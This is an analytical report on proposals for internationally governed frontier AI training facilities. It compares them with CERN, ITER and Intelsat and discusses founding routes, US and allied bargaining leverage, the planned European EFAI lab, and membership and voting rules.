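# Proposals for jointly supervised international frontier AI facilities

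## The proposals and the three organisations they copy

A joint frontier AI facility would be an international organisation with one or more sites where several states train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models under their shared authority. Researchers and think tanks have proposed versions of it since 2017, most often under the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Other names are "Multinational AGI Consortium" and "Intelsat for AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work, though some authors define it more or less strictly.

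No jointly supervised international frontier AI facility was operating at the end of 2026. The nearest thing to one is the planned "European Future AI Lab". Several European governments and their private partners plan to start it in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

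Current AI models are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. Training sets these weights. The computer has the model predict the next word in a piece of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this across trillions of words, and later stages reward the model for useful answers and completed tasks. The whole computation is called a training run. It produces a file of numbers, and anyone who copies that file has the model without paying for the run. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a model usually loses that status within a year.

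The expensive ingredient is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It puts the peak speed of the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, at 990 trillion operations per second, with about 30 percent of that achieved in practice, and the chip's rental price at about $5.60 an hour. On those figures, a GPT-4-sized run would take 10,000 H100s eleven weeks and cost a little over $100 million.

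Training runs have grown since, and a frontier developer needs its own cluster of tens of thousands of chips or more, with fast links between them and enough power to run them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) considers a run of 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030, which is 5,000 times GPT-4's, and estimates that a cluster typically costs about ten times as much as a run on it. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that the cost of the leading run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The cluster would therefore cost six times as much as the run in 2025, but only about three times as much in 2028. They project that the leading cluster of 2027 will cost $10.8 billion, so the European lab's first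 billion would buy roughly a tenth of it.

These projections are shaky and differ widely. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues project continued to 2030, the largest run would cost under $40 billion. A group of mid-sized countries could plausibly raise $40 billion, but almost certainly not $1 trillion.

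Money and chips are also not enough to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues point to Meta, which appears to have struggled to get there despite abundant compute, in part because it lacked enough leading researchers. Most training data is on the public internet, but the most expensive part, the labels and corrections that human experts write, usually belongs to the company that paid for it.

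### Why several states would build one together

Training a model costs the same whether ten thousand people or a billion go on to use it, but the cost of running it (inference) rises with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues base the economic case for pooling on this difference, because several states can split the fixed cost of training and then each pay for inference at home. Sastry and colleagues compare this to physics and space, where countries pooled funds for CERN, the fusion reactor ITER and the International Space Station because the equipment was too expensive for any university and for some countries.

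Cost alone is a weak reason for states to develop a model jointly, because a state that only wants to use frontier AI can buy access from a company or download an "open" model, whose developer publishes the weights. Sharing the cost of a new model only makes sense for a state that wants a model under its own control.

For one group of countries, the reason to share a facility is independence from the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues reproduce a count of computing capacity in October 2025, measured in equivalents of one H100 chip, that gives the United States about 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six G7 members 79,000 combined. They address what they call bridge powers, countries with real AI talent and resources but too little scale to develop frontier models alone. They argue that if such a country adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy its data,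 degrade the service or cut it off, but if it holds back, it falls behind in productivity, science and military capability. They do not see open models as a solution, because some open licences forbid most military uses and governments will probably stop developers from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also assumes that no middle power can match either country alone, but sets the more modest collective goal of preserving some technological choice.

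Others start from safety. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will do what its developers intend, or how to protect its weights from a determined state. Brundage observes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the people who are good at these problems work for competing organisations, so the best security engineer helps only one project, which may not be the most advanced. A single project could put them all to work on the system where mistakes would matter most. Sastry and colleagues add that each additional frontier developer may bring its own large upfront risk, which would make one developer easier to secure than six. They also give the counterargument that separate teams trying different approaches may find solutions faster. No one has good evidence on which effect is larger.

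The safety argument is usually tied to one about racing. When several developers are close together, any developer that stops to run another month of tests loses ground. Brundage wants one project to be far enough ahead that it can take its time and a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. Forethought puts a high value on even a few months' pause at the right moment.

The race is more dangerous between states. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if AI gives its first owner unassailable military dominance, the country in second place has an incentive to attack before the leader finishes. Disarmament worked for missiles partly because missiles have no use except as weapons, whereas giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up the medicine, science and wealth it could produce. Because a model is software and copying it costs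 almost nothing, the leader could end the race at any time by sharing it. But a promise to share is not credible, since either side could secretly keep a better model. They therefore conclude that the United States and China should jointly own the best laboratory in the world, so that each knows it has the best model because it helped make it.

The last step is the vulnerable one, because each government still has to believe that the other is not running something better elsewhere. The original credibility problem therefore remains. Sastry and colleagues offer a partial solution in which countries raise their investments in alternating steps, each matching the other. The more a country has invested in the joint project, the less likely it is to be hiding a second one of similar size.

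The goals of independence and restraint conflict, because a successful bridge-power laboratory would add a third competitor to a race that others want to end. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest that the two could still be compatible, since a technologically strong neutral coalition might calm a race by making it less disastrous to come second. They call this idea speculative. Every version of the proposals that ends the race does so by leaving only one developer, which raises the question of who controls it. Sastry and colleagues warn that centralisation could, in the worst case, hand the technology to an oppressive government, and Forethought lists concentration of power among its main hesitations.

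### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

The phrase covers institutions with little in common. Sastry and colleagues distinguish four possible objectives. The most general is to provide a shared computing service for any large AI research project, with users choosing what to research. The second is to apply AI to public goods such as clean energy or medical research. The third is to do safety research that improves human understanding and control of AI systems' behaviour. The fourth is for the institution to train frontier models itself, safely and for broadly shared benefit.

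Proposals for joint safety research have the most mainstream support. Chatham House sees a CERN for AI as a broker that could obtain access to companies' best models and let researchers compare their safety, bias and robustness. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues for an international research body to detect AI's risks and identify its benefits before governments regulate. The "AI Safety Project" of Ho and colleagues would have its own compute and engineers and would get models through agreements with the leading developers. Ho and colleagues warn that companies may refuse, because a researcher with deep access to a model can steal it or learn how to rebuild it, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the places where the risky systems are built.

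Ho and colleagues name CERN and ITER as models only for this safety project. They discuss the development of cutting-edge systems separately, under a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. Their precedents for it are the vaccine alliance Gavi, the Global Fund, and the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which all buy, hold and hand out something valuable. So Ho and colleagues, in one of the most careful early surveys of the subject, did not think that a frontier training facility would resemble CERN very much.

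(The real CERN also works on AI, and has a partnership with the French developer Mistral to apply it to science. That has nothing to do with the proposals that borrow its name.)

Frontier training is the hardest of the four objectives. A computing service or a safety institute can operate alongside private developers without having to match them. A facility that trains frontier models has to keep up with those developers or have governments restrain them, and it will own weights that other states would like to steal. Its members must also agree on who may use the models.

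### The main proposals

The earliest proposal came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called in 2017 for an international AI collaboration on the scale of CERN. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) records his reasons, which all concern doing good science rather than avoiding danger: worldwide sharing of results, participation by large numbers of scientists from different disciplines, and substantial funding for ambitious foundational research.

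*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) responds to the danger of advanced AI by proposing that one highly secure facility be the only place in the world allowed to develop it, with a moratorium everywhere else. Membership would be open to all states, perhaps with the United States and China as initial champions. MAGIC would first build provably safe systems that match existing models. It would move to more capable ones only if that worked, and otherwise stop and wait. The paper also allows for a looser variant, a network of fewer than ten laboratories. It expressly leaves aside the major question of whether such a moratorium is politically feasible.

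Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has described a more gradual route to something similar. A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would first design highly secure chips and data centres, because thieves would otherwise get whatever the coalition built. Its members would then work together on safety and agree on a plan for going well beyond human-level intelligence, and only then pool their capabilities and scale up. Brundage acknowledges that the idea has a low "policy readiness level", meaning that nobody has worked out a plan detailed enough for a government or company to act on.

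Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would split the compute for inference roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that cannot run it.

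MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" excludes China from the founding group, though China could join later. The founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and some countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The organisation would contract development to one or more existing companies, and the United States would hold a small majority of the votes. MacAskill presents the plan as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. Belfield has outlined a similar plan, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would pool funds for the largest clusters. Forethought defines AGI more strictly than most, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can do, at any level of expertise, and do them more cheaply. Hausenloy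 and colleagues quote a common definition that requires only better-than-human performance at "most" economically valuable work.

Two further proposals are motivated by independence. In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European institution that would include the EU, its close neighbours, and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Its mission would be trustworthy general-purpose AI, and it might push the frontier "one day", though it would not have to at the start. Despite the title, its research structure comes mainly from ARPA, the American defence research agency that gives individual programme directors money and wide freedom for a few years at a time.

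The other is the November 2025 Blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Blueprint proposes that bridge powers pool data centres they already own or plan, such as Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 AI chips, and five European "gigafactories" that are due to have more than 100,000 each by 2027. The partnership would bet on cheaper methods rather than try to match American spending, and on a market for reliable systems that the Blueprint argues the leading companies neglect. The Blueprint also counts talent as an advantage, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent readily available, since it includes people who left for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return.

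Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) wrote *A Joint International AI Lab* for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They compare a joint laboratory with a purely national "AGI Manhattan Project" and model the joint laboratory's operations on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. Their main concerns are leaks and what the laboratory should do if its own work reveals a threat to global security.

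The six proposals with the most definite shape compare as follows.

| Proposal | Intended members | Sites | Training by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | All willing states | One, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Banned above a compute threshold |
| Coalition, Brundage | Companies and countries, few at first | Possibly several | Outpaced by a large lead |
| European plan, CFG | EU and neighbours, UK, Switzerland, Canada | In-house teams plus partner institutions | Continues; companies are partners |
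| US-China laboratory, Goldstein and Salib | United States and China | One merged laboratory, location open | Continues |
| Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers | Pooled national data centres | Continues; the partnership competes |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | US and selected allies, then others | Several, half of the compute in the US | Members need approval above a compute threshold |

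### CERN, ITER and Intelsat

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and it came into being in 1954, partly to stop scientists from leaving for America after the war. By 2025 it had 25 member states. They share accelerators, machines that collide particles at very high energy. No member would have built the largest of these alone. The convention rules out military work and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. CERN has also cooperated with non-members. Sastry and colleagues note agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967 and observer status for Russia from 1991 to 2022.

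ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, meant to show that fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, can release far more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The project goes back to the 1985 Geneva summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, which Goldstein and Salib also cite because Reagan asked there whether the two superpowers would unite against an alien invasion. ITER's seven members signed the present agreement in 2006, and it took effect in 2007. They are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. ITER is the only one of the three organisations with the United States, China and Russia all among the builders. Members pay mostly in kind, by manufacturing parts of the machine, and share the resulting knowledge.

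Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, began in August 1964 under interim agreements between the United States and a small group of mainly Western countries. They set it up to build a worldwide communications satellite system, and its first satellite, Early Bird, went up the following year. Members jointly owned the satellites, contributed capital and earned a return on it, while telephone companies and broadcasters paid for the capacity they used. Permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. Membership eventually passed one hundred countries, and in 2001 the organisation became a private company.

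The fit with AI is loose in each case. CERN publishes the basic science it produces, and its members lose nothing by this because no one can do much harm, or earn much money, with a measurement of the Higgs boson. ITER has no product yet and is building an experiment that will not supply electricity to the grid even when it runs. Intelsat sold a product commercially, so its members had to agree on how to divide ownership and earnings. A frontier AI facility would resemble all three, because it would do research with unpredictable results on equipment that costs billions, and produce something with immediate commercial and military value.

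An AI facility's model weights would also be far easier to steal than a collider. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER as cases in which members keep control of a technology by concentrating it physically in one place. This works for a collider because the machine itself is what is valuable, but anyone who stole the file containing an AI model's weights would have most of what the members paid for. Publication on CERN's terms would give everyone the same file, which is why Sastry and colleagues would consider releasing weights only when the risk looked low enough, perhaps after better models had surpassed the one being released.

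Frontier AI already belongs to companies, which have their own clusters and paying customers. No company was building giant accelerators when CERN was founded in 1954, and there was hardly a private fusion industry when the ITER agreement was signed in 2006. Of the three precedents, only Intelsat started from a similar position. AT&T put its own satellite, Telstar, into orbit in 1962. In the same year, Congress gave the American role in international satellite communications to a new corporation, Comsat, which later managed Intelsat's system in its early years.

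## How a founding agreement could be reached

States normally create an international organisation by treaty. Governments negotiate and sign a text, which takes effect once enough of them have ratified it, usually by a vote in parliament. Getting from a proposal to a treaty in force can take decades. Frontier models become outdated so quickly that a joint AI facility would have to be founded unusually fast, as only one of the three organisations that the proposals copy was.

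### Three founding timelines

CERN began with a proposal from the French physicist Louis de Broglie, who called for a shared European laboratory in a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Six months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, to help set up regional laboratories, which gave the idea a sponsor that could call governments together. In February 1952 eleven states signed a temporary agreement creating a provisional council to design the machines and choose a site. The council picked Geneva that October. The permanent convention followed in July 1953 and took effect in September 1954, when enough states had ratified it. Workers had started digging four months earlier, and the first accelerator started up in 1957.

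ITER began with heads of government and still took 21 years to reach its present agreement. Within a year of the Geneva summit of November 1985, the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community had agreed to design a reactor together. Conceptual design started in 1988, a formal agreement on engineering design followed in 1992, and the members approved a final design only in 2001. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had left the project. The United States rejoined in 2003, the year China and South Korea joined. After a long contest over the site, the members signed the present agreement in November 2006.

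Intelsat started as American policy. Kennedy announced a worldwide satellite system in May 1961, Congress created Comsat in August 1962, and the interim agreements followed two years later. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal or commitment | December 1949 | November 1985 | May 1961 |
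| Temporary agreement | February 1952, for planning | 1992, for engineering design | August 1964, for building and operating |
| Lasting agreement signed | July 1953 | November 2006 | From August 1971 |
| Lasting agreement in force | September 1954 | October 2007 | February 1973 |
| First machine in operation | 1957 | None by the end of 2026 | April 1965 |

Intelsat's permanent treaty took almost twelve years from the first commitment, while CERN's took less than five. Intelsat still began operating quickly because it did not wait for that treaty. All three organisations used some form of temporary agreement, but CERN's and ITER's covered only preparation, whereas Intelsat's allowed it to own satellites, launch them and charge for their use.

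Even Intelsat's pace would be slow for AI. If a government committed to a joint facility in December 2026 and the project then moved at that pace, the first product would appear in late 2030.

### Why Intelsat was quick

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that Intelsat was founded quickly because the leading state was in a hurry, few parties were negotiating, and they agreed to settle the hardest disputes later.

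The United States was in a hurry because of the space race. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space, Kennedy asked aides what the United States could do to win. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global communications satellite system. The United States was behind in the space race overall but ahead in communications satellites, so a satellite system offered an early victory.

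Washington also wanted to act before AT&T, which had told the American telecoms regulator in the summer of 1960 that it planned its own global system. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to serve the poor countries where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. Plans to expand the capacity of new transatlantic cables by 1966 also threatened to take away the satellites' customers.

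The American government first had to settle an internal disagreement over whether Comsat should be privately or publicly owned. The Defense Department wanted a private owner because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments, and so did the Justice Department, which worried about monopoly. The result was a private company with some state influence. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half of Comsat's shares and the general public held the other half, while the President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

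The United States had not yet held talks with other countries. Within a month of the 1962 Act, it had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would drag out any UN process, and that developing countries would insist on one vote per country. It expected the most opposition from European governments, which wanted to protect their cable and radio networks to their colonies, so it insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans responded by negotiating as a bloc, which strengthened their position but also reduced the number of parties negotiating. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology was not good enough and settled for the best deal they could get.

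Under the deal, the United States would dominate at first and give up some control later. The interim agreements gave it a majority of the votes and made Comsat the manager. In return, it promised to convene negotiations on definitive terms. Those terms would have to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect what members had invested, and let all of them contribute to policy. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would have more bargaining power in the later negotiations. For the same reason, the American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

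The second round opened in February 1969. It took three full conferences, a preparatory committee, a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia, and a working group that met through most of 1970. The definitive agreements took effect four years after the talks began, about twice as long as the first round had taken. The United States lost its voting majority, Comsat's role as manager ended after a transition that ran until 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

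By then, however, the early decisions had been made on American terms. Most importantly, the United States had pushed through the choice of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simple ground stations. These suited both its military and its plans for the developing world. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that the United States traded long-term influence for speed and early control, and that it might accept a similar trade for AGI.

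### How much of this carries over to AI

MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" includes the same trade. The draft treaty he published with Forethought is an interim arrangement. Its members would agree on definitive terms within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever comes first.

The Europeans of 1964 could wait for better terms because their technology was catching up and a few years of American control over telephone satellites could do them no lasting harm. With AGI, the leader's advantage might grow during the interim period. MacAskill thinks that a transition to superintelligence could follow very soon after AGI, and that countries left out of it risk total disempowerment. Five years after AGI is therefore a bad time to renegotiate with whoever controls it. A promise of better terms later is worth little unless the other members can enforce it, so MacAskill adds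 physical safeguards, such as kill switches in the data centres that every founding government could use. If these safeguards didn't work, the interim agreement would in effect be permanent.

MacAskill and Hadshar raise the same problem from the American side, arguing that a state that expects its dominance to increase has less reason to agree to later concessions in exchange for early control. Both sides of the Intelsat bargain therefore relied on an expectation that may be false for AI.

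Another difficulty is that leading AI companies own their models and most of the chips. With satellites, the American government had developed much of the early technology itself and had a monopoly on rockets, so AT&T could not have put up a network without its help. Governments do control some things that AI companies need. MacAskill suggests that governments could waive planning and environmental rules for data centres, commission power plants, and commit to buying very large numbers of chips years in advance. He also proposes funding training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would give the companies that win the contracts a reason to take part. Similarly, the carriers received half the shares in Comsat, the company that was taking their market. But Congress acted before AT&T had a satellite business to lose, whereas today's AI developers already have more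 than a billion users.

Military value is a harder obstacle. Satellites had military uses, but these could be separated from civilian ones. The Defense Department planned to put everything except classified traffic on the civilian network, and militaries built their own systems for the rest. Even so, American export controls made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from the military programmes. The uses of a general AI model are harder to separate, because the same weights can help to plan a drug trial or a cyberattack. MacAskill and Hadshar think that an organisation limited to the Five Eyes countries would avoid much of the problem, since these countries already share intelligence. Alternatively, a few founders could have full access to the technology and later members a restricted version. They also speculate that AI itself might one day monitor how members use a shared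 model. These ideas are reasonable, but the first two work by reducing the number of states that fully share the technology.

The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. To run a global satellite system, it needed other countries to allocate radio frequencies and accept ground stations on their territory, but it could build the satellites alone. American companies can sell an AI model abroad over the internet without a treaty, but they cannot build one without foreign suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Many leading researchers are also foreign. MacAskill and Hadshar note that this dependence should get the allies better terms but could also slow the talks, since the Europeans settled quickly in 1964 partly because they had little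 to bargain with.

They are more optimistic about the amount at stake. They put the satellite communications market at around $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and argue that states will accept unequal terms when even a small share is worth an enormous amount. That is plausible for a country with no hope of building AGI itself, but it does much less to explain why the leading country would give up any of the market.

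### What might bring the United States in

In MacAskill's sequence, a few democratic countries first form a coalition and agree on a common position, while campaigners inside the United States persuade its government to open talks. The coalition then makes a deal with the United States, and other countries are invited to join on the existing terms. The coalition forms first, with the European bloc of 1964 as a precedent, because countries that negotiate one by one are easier to play off against each other.

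Forethought lists carrots and sticks that the coalition could use. Among the carrots, partners would pay part of the cost and supply researchers, who might otherwise refuse to help one country dominate the world. MacAskill thinks some of the best American researchers would be more willing to join an international project than a government one, and more willing to put up with its security rules. Allies could promise the project priority for chips, get manufacturers to expand, and refuse to supply countries that had not agreed to stop frontier training. Shared control would also make it harder for any one person or agency to seize the technology, a protection that Americans have reason to want as well.

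Allies could press the United States to agree, using measures that range from plausible to alarming. They could withhold chips or chip-making machines, or threaten to sell them to China. They could also forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or stockpile chips and release them only to an international project. Another option is to start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", named after the aircraft maker that European countries created to compete with American manufacturers. The most extreme measures MacAskill mentions are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

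MacAskill concedes that many of these demands are far outside what anyone would now expect, and his defence of them depends on how important American leaders think AI will be. If they think it will be about as important as electricity or the internet, the main attraction of a joint project is sharing the cost. If they expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself so fast that it makes many decades' worth of progress in a year, other governments will probably expect it too, and threats that look absurd today become believable. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the coalition would be asking for so little that the United States would still decide most things.

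This last argument could also weaken support for the agreement among the partners. They gain little if the United States gives up little, and their parliaments may question the expense.

The chip threat also has a weakness. The most powerful version would come from Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out of the founding group so that China might agree to join. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so it is very unlikely to cut off American chip companies. The Netherlands has more freedom, but ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington some say over where they go. The leverage would shrink further if the United States built its own supply chain or bought enough chips before the talks began. A coalition that wants to use the threat should therefore start early, when few governments believe the stakes are high enough to justify it.

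The case for joining is simpler for the allies. MacAskill assumes that if they stay out, the United States will build AGI anyway, leaving them with no say over it and no assured share of the benefits. Non-members would also have an incentive to cooperate. Those that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, a small ownership share, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

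### Starting without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues propose that bridge powers reach an agreement without waiting for the United States. These countries would pool existing and planned data centres, so they would need to agree on access and shared research before agreeing on a new site. Proceeding without the United States avoids the hardest negotiation but also loses the largest potential contributor.

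The two routes could merge. A bridge-power laboratory would be the coalition that MacAskill wants to exist in advance, and it would make the "Airbus" threat to build a rival system credible. The Europeans had to drop the same threat in 1964 because they could not have built one. So the better the laboratory's models are, the more it would strengthen its members' bargaining position, and a laboratory that trailed by several years would add little.

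A small version of this cooperation has begun. *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Canada has obtained access to Jupiter in Germany and the other EU-funded supercomputers for its researchers and start-ups. It adds that Europe and Canada together still do not match the giant data centres under construction in the United States. The arrangement gives Canadians time on European machines and falls far short of a joint programme to train a model, but it shows that governments can pool computing across the Atlantic without first founding an organisation.

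### What governments had done by December 2026

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the parent of the planned European laboratory, was the only government initiative that came close to a jointly governed facility for training frontier models. The other initiatives provide computing to outside users, fund research, or set up talks about rules.

The European Union has used the CERN comparison most often. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. In February 2025 she announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models. The Commission also presented the gigafactories as a kind of CERN for AI. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who helped found the European AI research network CLAIRE, have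 objected that the gigafactories are not a CERN for AI.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be publicly backed businesses whose customers decide what to train, whereas CERN's members decide together which machines to build and employ the people who build them. An EU regulation adopted at the start of 2026 created the legal basis for public support, and the Commission opened a call for up to seven sites on 30 July. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by Open Future, which follows European digital policy, reports that the Commission expects each site to need at least €4–5 billion and that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". It describes the public money as guaranteed demand for the operators, and quotes von der Leyen as saying that the purpose is to help start-ups develop, train and deploy their models.

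The amount of public money is unclear. *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d'euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (Loupia, 2026) reports €5 billion from Brussels, the support of eighteen member states, and a total target of more than €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) counts only about €1 billion as committed and notes that the chips will still be American. On either figure, most of the money has to come from elsewhere. Abecassis and colleagues relied on a 2027 completion date for five of these sites, which looks too early given that bidding was only just under way in mid-2026.

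RAISE, the EU's programme for AI in science, is closer in spirit to the research council that von der Leyen promised. Breizh-info's *Intelligence artificielle : l'Europe lance RAISE pour ne pas décrocher en science* (2026) reports a starting budget of €107 million and a target of more than €3 billion a year by 2028. RAISE is about using AI in research, so it could fully succeed without training a frontier model.

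EFAI is more ambitious. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit research laboratory that will pool public computing and private investment. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the Commission, and European leaders launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits (the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl) and the American chip maker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

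The choice of legal form may affect speed more than money does. EFAI's founders intend to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a type of organisation that already exists in EU law. At least three member states apply for one and the Commission approves it, so no parliament has to ratify a new treaty. The Élysée says the Commission will fast-track the approval. If the laboratory opens on schedule in 2027, it will have taken about half a year to go from launch to operation, less time than Intelsat took. Only EU countries can count on this route, so a facility that included the United States or Japan as a full founder would probably still need its own international agreement.

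It is less certain that EFAI counts as a frontier facility. Telecompaper describes a laboratory that will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Élysée emphasizes research "beyond large language models" that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing for universities. It also promises open science, which would be hard to reconcile with tight control over a dangerous model. EFAI could well become a good laboratory for new methods without ever training one of the world's most capable models. It also gives its members no way to restrain anyone else, so it belongs with the proposals that aim for independence and does little for those who want to end an AI race.

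The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is more modest. The Swiss government launched it with universities and computing centres at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, to give researchers, especially those in poorer countries, access to supercomputers, data and expertise. It shares machines that its partners already run and does not train frontier models under the joint authority of governments.

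Support for a joint facility has also come from inside the industry. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke of an international equivalent of CERN in which the best researchers would take the final steps towards AGI together, carefully and scientifically. He added that this would need international agreement, because one company or country acting alone would achieve little. His support is notable given his position, but he was describing a hope, and his company did not offer to hand over its models or chips.

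Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States and China would hold a bilateral dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. These steps could build some of the trust that Goldstein and Salib's proposed joint laboratory would require, but the two governments have announced no shared research or site.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would also set rules and leave development with the companies and countries that already do it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The independent checks could be useful to a later joint facility, since its members would need some way to tell whether anyone was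 training a rival model outside it.

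## Membership, ownership and votes

The founders of a joint facility would have to decide who may join, who owns the models, and how to count votes when members disagree. The likely members have very unequal computing capacity. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, 15 percent in China and 5 percent in the European Union. Equal votes would let countries that bring little compute make most of the decisions, while votes weighted by compute or money could let the largest member decide almost everything alone.

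### Three ways to share authority

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, gives each CERN member state one vote on the Council, while contributions depend on national income. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting. Starting a new research programme, appointing a Director-General or setting the scale of contributions needs two-thirds of all members, currently 17 of 25. Admitting a new member or amending the convention needs the agreement of every member.

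A CERN member can stay out of individual programmes as long as it takes part in at least one of the core ones. It pays nothing towards the programmes it skips and normally has no vote on them. A similar rule at an AI facility could let a member that thought a training run too dangerous or too expensive skip it without leaving the organisation. CERN publishes its results, so a state that skips a programme still gets the science. An AI facility would have to decide whether to give the model to members that skipped the run, and if it did, every member would be tempted to let the others pay.

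Equal votes suit countries of similar size, so they fit bridge powers better than a group that includes the United States. If the United States and eight allies used CERN's rule of one vote per country, the allies could outvote the United States on how to spend a budget it had mostly funded. The United States kept the first Intelsat talks away from the UN partly to avoid equal voting. Bridge powers would have a smaller version of the same problem. If EU countries joined separately, they could easily outvote Canada, Japan and South Korea, but if the EU joined as a single member, Germany and France would have to share one vote.

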